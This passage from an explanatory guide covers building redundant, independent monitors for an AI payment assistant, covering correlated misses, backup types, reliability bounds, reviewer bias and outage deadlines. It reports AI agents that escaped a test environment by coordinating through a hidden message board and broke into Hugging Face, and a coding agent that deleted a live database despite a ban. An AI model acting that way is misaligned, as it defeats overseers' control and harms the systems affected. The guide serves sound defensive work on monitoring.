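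Reusing a test set also makes its results less reliable. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a monitor on the same 200 harmful cases, and every version has a true miss rate of 5%. If their results vary independently, the best version will typically miss about 5 cases instead of the expected 10, which makes it look twice as good as it is. Afrin and Shihab describe the same selection effect for answers. Testing the chosen version on 200 new cases would correct the estimate.

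Testers who did not develop the monitors should write some of the test cases and keep them out of the training data. Keeping them out takes continuing care. The Next Web reports that a mechanism Anthropic relied on to exclude data from training failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations leaked into the training data. The testers can report the miss rate for each type of harm without revealing the hidden cases. They should replace a case once the developers have seen it or adjusted a monitor in response to it.

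A good score on hidden cases is evidence that the developers have not just fitted the monitors to the examples they knew. It is weaker evidence that the monitors will catch attacks the testers did not think of, particularly if the testers and developers work from the same policy. At the hospital, an outside fraud specialist might think of payments that neither group had considered.

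## Choosing a different backup and keeping it working

Reading the cases that every monitor missed often reveals what kind of backup would help. If the hospital's payment log left out the evidence, the hospital needs a monitor that uses another source of data. It needs a monitor that judges the evidence differently if the evidence was in the log but the existing monitors misread it.

### Five kinds of backup

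The table compares five backups that the hospital could add to a language-model judge.

| Backup | No longer shared | Still shared | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vendor's model | Safety training and perhaps the base model | Public training data, payment log, written policy | Harmless cases that resemble harmful ones |
| Probe | Reliance on what the AI assistant writes | The assistant's blind spots, if it never registers the problem | Harmless cases unlike the probe's training examples |
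| Fixed rule or formal check | Learned judgement | Payment log, written policy | Legitimate exceptions |
| Monitor with a different record | Evidence | Perhaps the base model and policy | Typing errors and late updates |
| Human reviewer | Base model and training | Payment log, policy and any verdict already seen | Unusual but legitimate cases |

Another vendor's model is usually the easiest backup to buy, but the evidence that it will avoid the same mistakes is mixed. In the experiments on programs and judges, combining different models often reduced shared errors, though sometimes only slightly. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine language models. At least 62% had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same mistakes. Those models were writing code, not checking it, so the result may not apply to monitors. The hospital should ask to test the new model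 on a mix of ordinary payments and frauds its own monitors missed. A model that catches those frauds only by flagging many ordinary payments may not be worth adding.

A probe can help where the text leaves something out, which may be happening more often. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

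Such a monitor can still be a useful backup if it catches some of what the text readers miss. That needs testing, since the errors of probes can be as correlated as those of text answers. A probe may also become less accurate when the model it monitors is updated. Running one requires access to the model's activations, so a hospital that rents its assistant would need the vendor to run the probe.

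The probe's position matters too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes layered monitoring in which probes check every token, or piece of text, that a model produces. The later layers can't catch what the probes miss if they never receive those cases, but sending them a random sample of unflagged cases would at least show how often the probes miss something.

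Fixed rules and formal checks don't share a language model's habits. A tool that monitors a program's memory use will report the same error however persuasive the comments in the code are. Ghanem considers the weakness of such tools to be their coverage, not their independence, since a memory checker would not detect a login page that admits the wrong people. A mathematical proof also depends on assumptions. The proof that the seL4 operating-system kernel meets its specification assumes that the compiler, the hardware and the start-up code work correctly.

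Fixed barriers can also work when an AI system ignores its instructions. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit ban on changes. The vendor responded by automatically separating development data from live data, making it easier to undo changes, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

A fixed rule raises a false alarm when it flags a legitimate exception. Suppose the hospital makes 2,000 payments a month and holds the first payment to any new account until someone phones the supplier. If ten suppliers really change banks that month, the rule will delay 0.5% of payments and require ten phone calls.

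When the payment log can't reveal a fraud, the best addition is probably a monitor that checks a different record, such as the bank's information about who owns the account. Zanolini (2026) found in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that monitors reading the same record tended to be misled together, so the number of separate records mattered more than the number of votes.

Two files are not separate records if one is a copy of the other. If a clerk updates the hospital's supplier list from the fraudster's email, a monitor that compares the payment with the list will find a match. The hospital should ask who can change each record and where those people get their information.

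### Pairing a complex monitor with a very simple one

Multiplying two monitors' miss rates is safe only if their misses are independent, which is hard to show. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found that engineers can multiply a different pair of probabilities when one component is very simple.

Their example is the reactor shutdown system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. Its main channel is software with about 100,000 lines of code, which was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup channel is hard-wired and much simpler. Either channel can shut down the reactor by itself.

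Nobody could plausibly claim that the software had no faults, but engineers might be 99% sure that the simple channel has no design fault that could ever make it fail when needed. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". Their calculation leaves out failures caused by broken parts because engineers understand these better and can add them separately.

Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. If the simple channel is perfect, the system can't fail. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex channel does. The system then fails only if the complex channel fails on this demand and the simple channel is imperfect, so

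P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB.

If pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, the limit is 1 in 100,000.

Whether the simple channel has a fault anywhere does not change from one demand to the next, so a hard demand that defeats the complex channel is no evidence about whether the simple one has a fault. The same reasoning doesn't work for the miss rates of two ordinary monitors, because hard cases tend to defeat both.

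The limit of 1 in 100,000 combines a failure rate with a degree of confidence, so nobody should expect to observe failures at that rate. The two channels will never fail together through a design fault if the simple channel is perfect, but they could fail together as often as once in 1,000 demands if it isn't.

Engineers also have to estimate pA and pB, and a doubt about one can affect the other. If the complex channel fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the simple channel's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C, the probability that something common to both channels defeats them:

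P(both fail) ≤ C + pA × pB.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, in line with a recommended limit on claims about common-cause faults in British nuclear plants. In the example, this doubles the total to 2 in 100,000. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later returned to this difficulty in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, because an engineer's beliefs about the two channels may still be linked.

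Shared sensors are one reason for including C. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor method of removing false spikes from data about the aircraft's angle to the airflow. The software that processed the data had no diverse backup, so it could be a single point of failure even in an aircraft with diverse software elsewhere.

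Few AI monitors could serve as the simple channel. A classifier that misses 1% of harmful cases is certainly imperfect, so pB is 1 and the formula provides no benefit. A fixed rule is a better candidate if it is short enough to check completely. But a single failure in testing would show that the rule is imperfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the entire channel.

The rule must also cover the harm in question. Suppose 60% of frauds against the hospital involve a new account, and the hospital is 90% sure that its rule will always stop those. Its judge misses 5% of frauds of each kind. Leaving C aside, at most 0.5% of new-account frauds would get past both. The rule doesn't cover the other 40% of frauds, and the judge misses 5% of those, so the limit for all frauds is 2.3% rather than 0.5%.

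### Reviewers who have already seen the verdict

People learn differently from language models, so the two should make fewer of the same mistakes. Ghanem cites evidence that small changes to an input can reliably fool AI classifiers but affect people much less, and only under severe time pressure.

A reviewer can lose this advantage by seeing the machine's verdict first. According to research by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Ghanem, both experts and novices check less carefully when an automated system is usually right, and training does little to prevent this. People became more vigilant again when the system's reliability varied. In a study by Perry and colleagues, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

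Buçinca and colleagues reduced this over-reliance by having people form a judgement before they saw the machine's answer. None of these studies measured how often a person and an AI monitor miss the same problem. Ghanem considers the evidence indirect and offers only a hypothesis that seeing the machine's verdict first makes a reviewer's misses overlap more with the machine's.

To test this, the hospital could take 40 planted frauds that its judge approved, mix them with ordinary payments and give them to two groups of reviewers. One group would see the judge's verdict at the start, and the other only after recording a decision. If the first group caught 8 of the frauds and the second caught 20, the first group would have missed 12 more because it saw the verdict early.

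The hospital should routinely compare how often reviewers overrule the judge with how often the judge is wrong. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrules a machine with a known error rate is not really reviewing it. Reviewers also need enough time for each case. They need regular practice without the machine too, because otherwise they may lose the skill they need when it fails.

If there are too many cases to review properly, Ghanem expects people to catch more by checking a sample carefully than by approving every action. This is also untested, and checking a sample afterwards is suitable only for actions the hospital can undo.

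### Finding a monitor that has stopped

Some monitors stop working without anyone noticing. Suppose a monitor fails silently L times a year, at random, and someone checks it every T years. On average, each failure lasts half the interval before a check reveals it, so the monitor is dead for about

L × T ÷ 2

of the time. With two failures a year and monthly checks, this is 2 × (1 ÷ 12) ÷ 2, or about 8%. The formula works as long as failures between checks are uncommon, and any repair time comes on top.

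The table assumes that the monitor fails silently twice a year, and that it misses 5% of harmful cases while running and all of them while down.

| Check every | Share of time dead | Harmful cases missed overall |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 8% | 13% |
| Week | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Day | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Hour | 0.01% | 5.0% |

Checking a monitor more often can reduce misses more than replacing it with a better one. A monitor that misses only 1% of cases while running would still miss about 9% overall if the hospital checked it once a month, whereas the original monitor would miss 5.3% with daily checks.

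Each check should include a planted harmful case, which should raise an alarm, and a harmless one, which should not. Checking only that the monitor's server responds would miss a monitor that returns the same score for everything, as Cloudflare's older bot detector did.

Checking the two monitors at different times also helps, because each is most likely to be down just before its check. If each fails silently twice a year, independently of the other, and the hospital checks them together once a month, both will be down at once about 0.8% of the time, or three days a year. Checking the second monitor two weeks after the first reduces this to about 0.5%, or two days, with no extra checks.

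### When nobody switches the monitor on

Regular checks will not help if the monitor never covered the activity. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had monitors reading models' written reasoning during many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors did not run on these tests.

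OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic for future incidents, because OpenAI used what it learned from this one to improve its monitoring for the same kinds of behaviour.

OpenAI's staff also had earlier evidence that something was wrong. The agents had been using a service for storing software packages as a message board to share ways of reaching the internet. In late May, one team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled an outage of the service in early July didn't know the board existed or why it mattered.

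Engineers rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board and internet access again. OpenAI did not discover their activity until a security alert on 19 July. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

One lesson in OpenAI's technical report on the incident is that security controls must be independent of one another across prevention, detection and mitigation. The response in early July shows why a restart needs its own approval. Engineers had repaired the service, but the people in charge did not yet understand what the agents had been doing with it.

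OpenAI now requires monitoring for all evaluations and trial-and-error training in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its Astra models, the requirement covers any use of tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps take the full time, the activity could continue for an hour, but the teams don't have to prove that the danger is real before pausing it.

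### How long to run with a monitor down

OpenAI's two announcements explain what happens when a monitor raises an alarm, but not how long work may continue while a monitor is out of service. Nuclear plants have detailed limits of this kind. The NRC's standard technical specifications for Westinghouse reactors, which individual plants can adapt, include rules for the diesel generators that supply emergency power.

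If one of two generators stops working, the operators must check within an hour that the outside power lines are correctly connected. Within 24 hours, they must confirm that the second generator doesn't have the same fault or start it to show that it works. They usually have 72 hours to repair the first. If both generators are out, they have two hours to restore one. Operators who miss a repair deadline must begin shutting down the plant and stop the nuclear reaction within six hours.

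The deadlines depend on how much protection remains, and the 24-hour check addresses the risk that the same cause could also disable the remaining protection. TAT-14's first fault went unrepaired for about three weeks, and a similar deadline could have prompted its customers to arrange another path during that time.

The hospital could adapt this approach to its classifier and judge. The times below are illustrative.

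| Situation | Who is told | What stops | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor is down | On-call engineer and payments manager | Payments to new accounts and those above £10,000 | Test the other monitor within 1 hour; repair within 24 hours |
| The cause is unknown | The same people and the vendor | The same payments | Rule out the same fault in the other monitor within 4 hours |
| Both monitors are down | The same people and the finance director | All payments by the assistant | No payments until one monitor passes a test |
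| Alarms don't reach anyone | On-call engineer, by telephone | All payments by the assistant | No payments until a test alarm gets through |

If the hospital misses a deadline, the assistant should stop making payments and staff should take over. Payments that the hospital can easily reverse may be safe to continue for longer. Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important factor in how much an AI system may do by itself, and has people decide whether to disable a control. The hospital should name the person who can make that decision, practise stopping the assistant, and record how long it takes.

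Joint miss rates can help set the deadlines. In the earlier example, monitor A misses 10% of harmful cases, monitor B misses 5%, and both miss the same 2.5%. Harmful cases therefore get through four times as often when B is down, and twice as often when A is down, as when both are running.

If the hospital will accept an increase in the yearly joint miss rate from 2.5% to 2.75%, it can run without B for about 12 days a year, or without A for about 36. These limits apply if harmful cases arrive evenly. A fraudster who learns of an outage could send many at once, so the riskiest payments should stop as soon as an outage begins.

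### When to check independence again

A change can make the last measurement of the monitors' joint misses out of date even if every monitor is still running. The table lists changes that should prompt a new measurement.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or fine-tuning in a monitor | Joint misses and false alarms |
| New version of the AI assistant | Joint misses on the new version's actions; accuracy of any probe |
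| New vendor, or a vendor's new base model | List of dependencies, then joint misses |
| Rerouted service or new cloud region | List of dependencies, then a deliberate cut of any shared service |
| New policy or log format | Planted cases from start to finish |
| Unexplained outage, or a harmful case that passed every monitor | Search for a shared cause before normal work resumes |

Before a planned update, the hospital can run the old and new versions of a monitor side by side on the same cases. It should also avoid updating the two monitors on the same day, so that one faulty release is less likely to disable both.

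Ghanem recommends recording each measurement alongside the decisions it justified. Suppose the hospital lets its assistant make payments of up to £10,000 without human review because its classifier and judge had few joint misses. If a vendor then replaces the model behind the judge, the record will show that the £10,000 limit rests on a measurement of the old model. The hospital can lower the limit until it has tested the new one.
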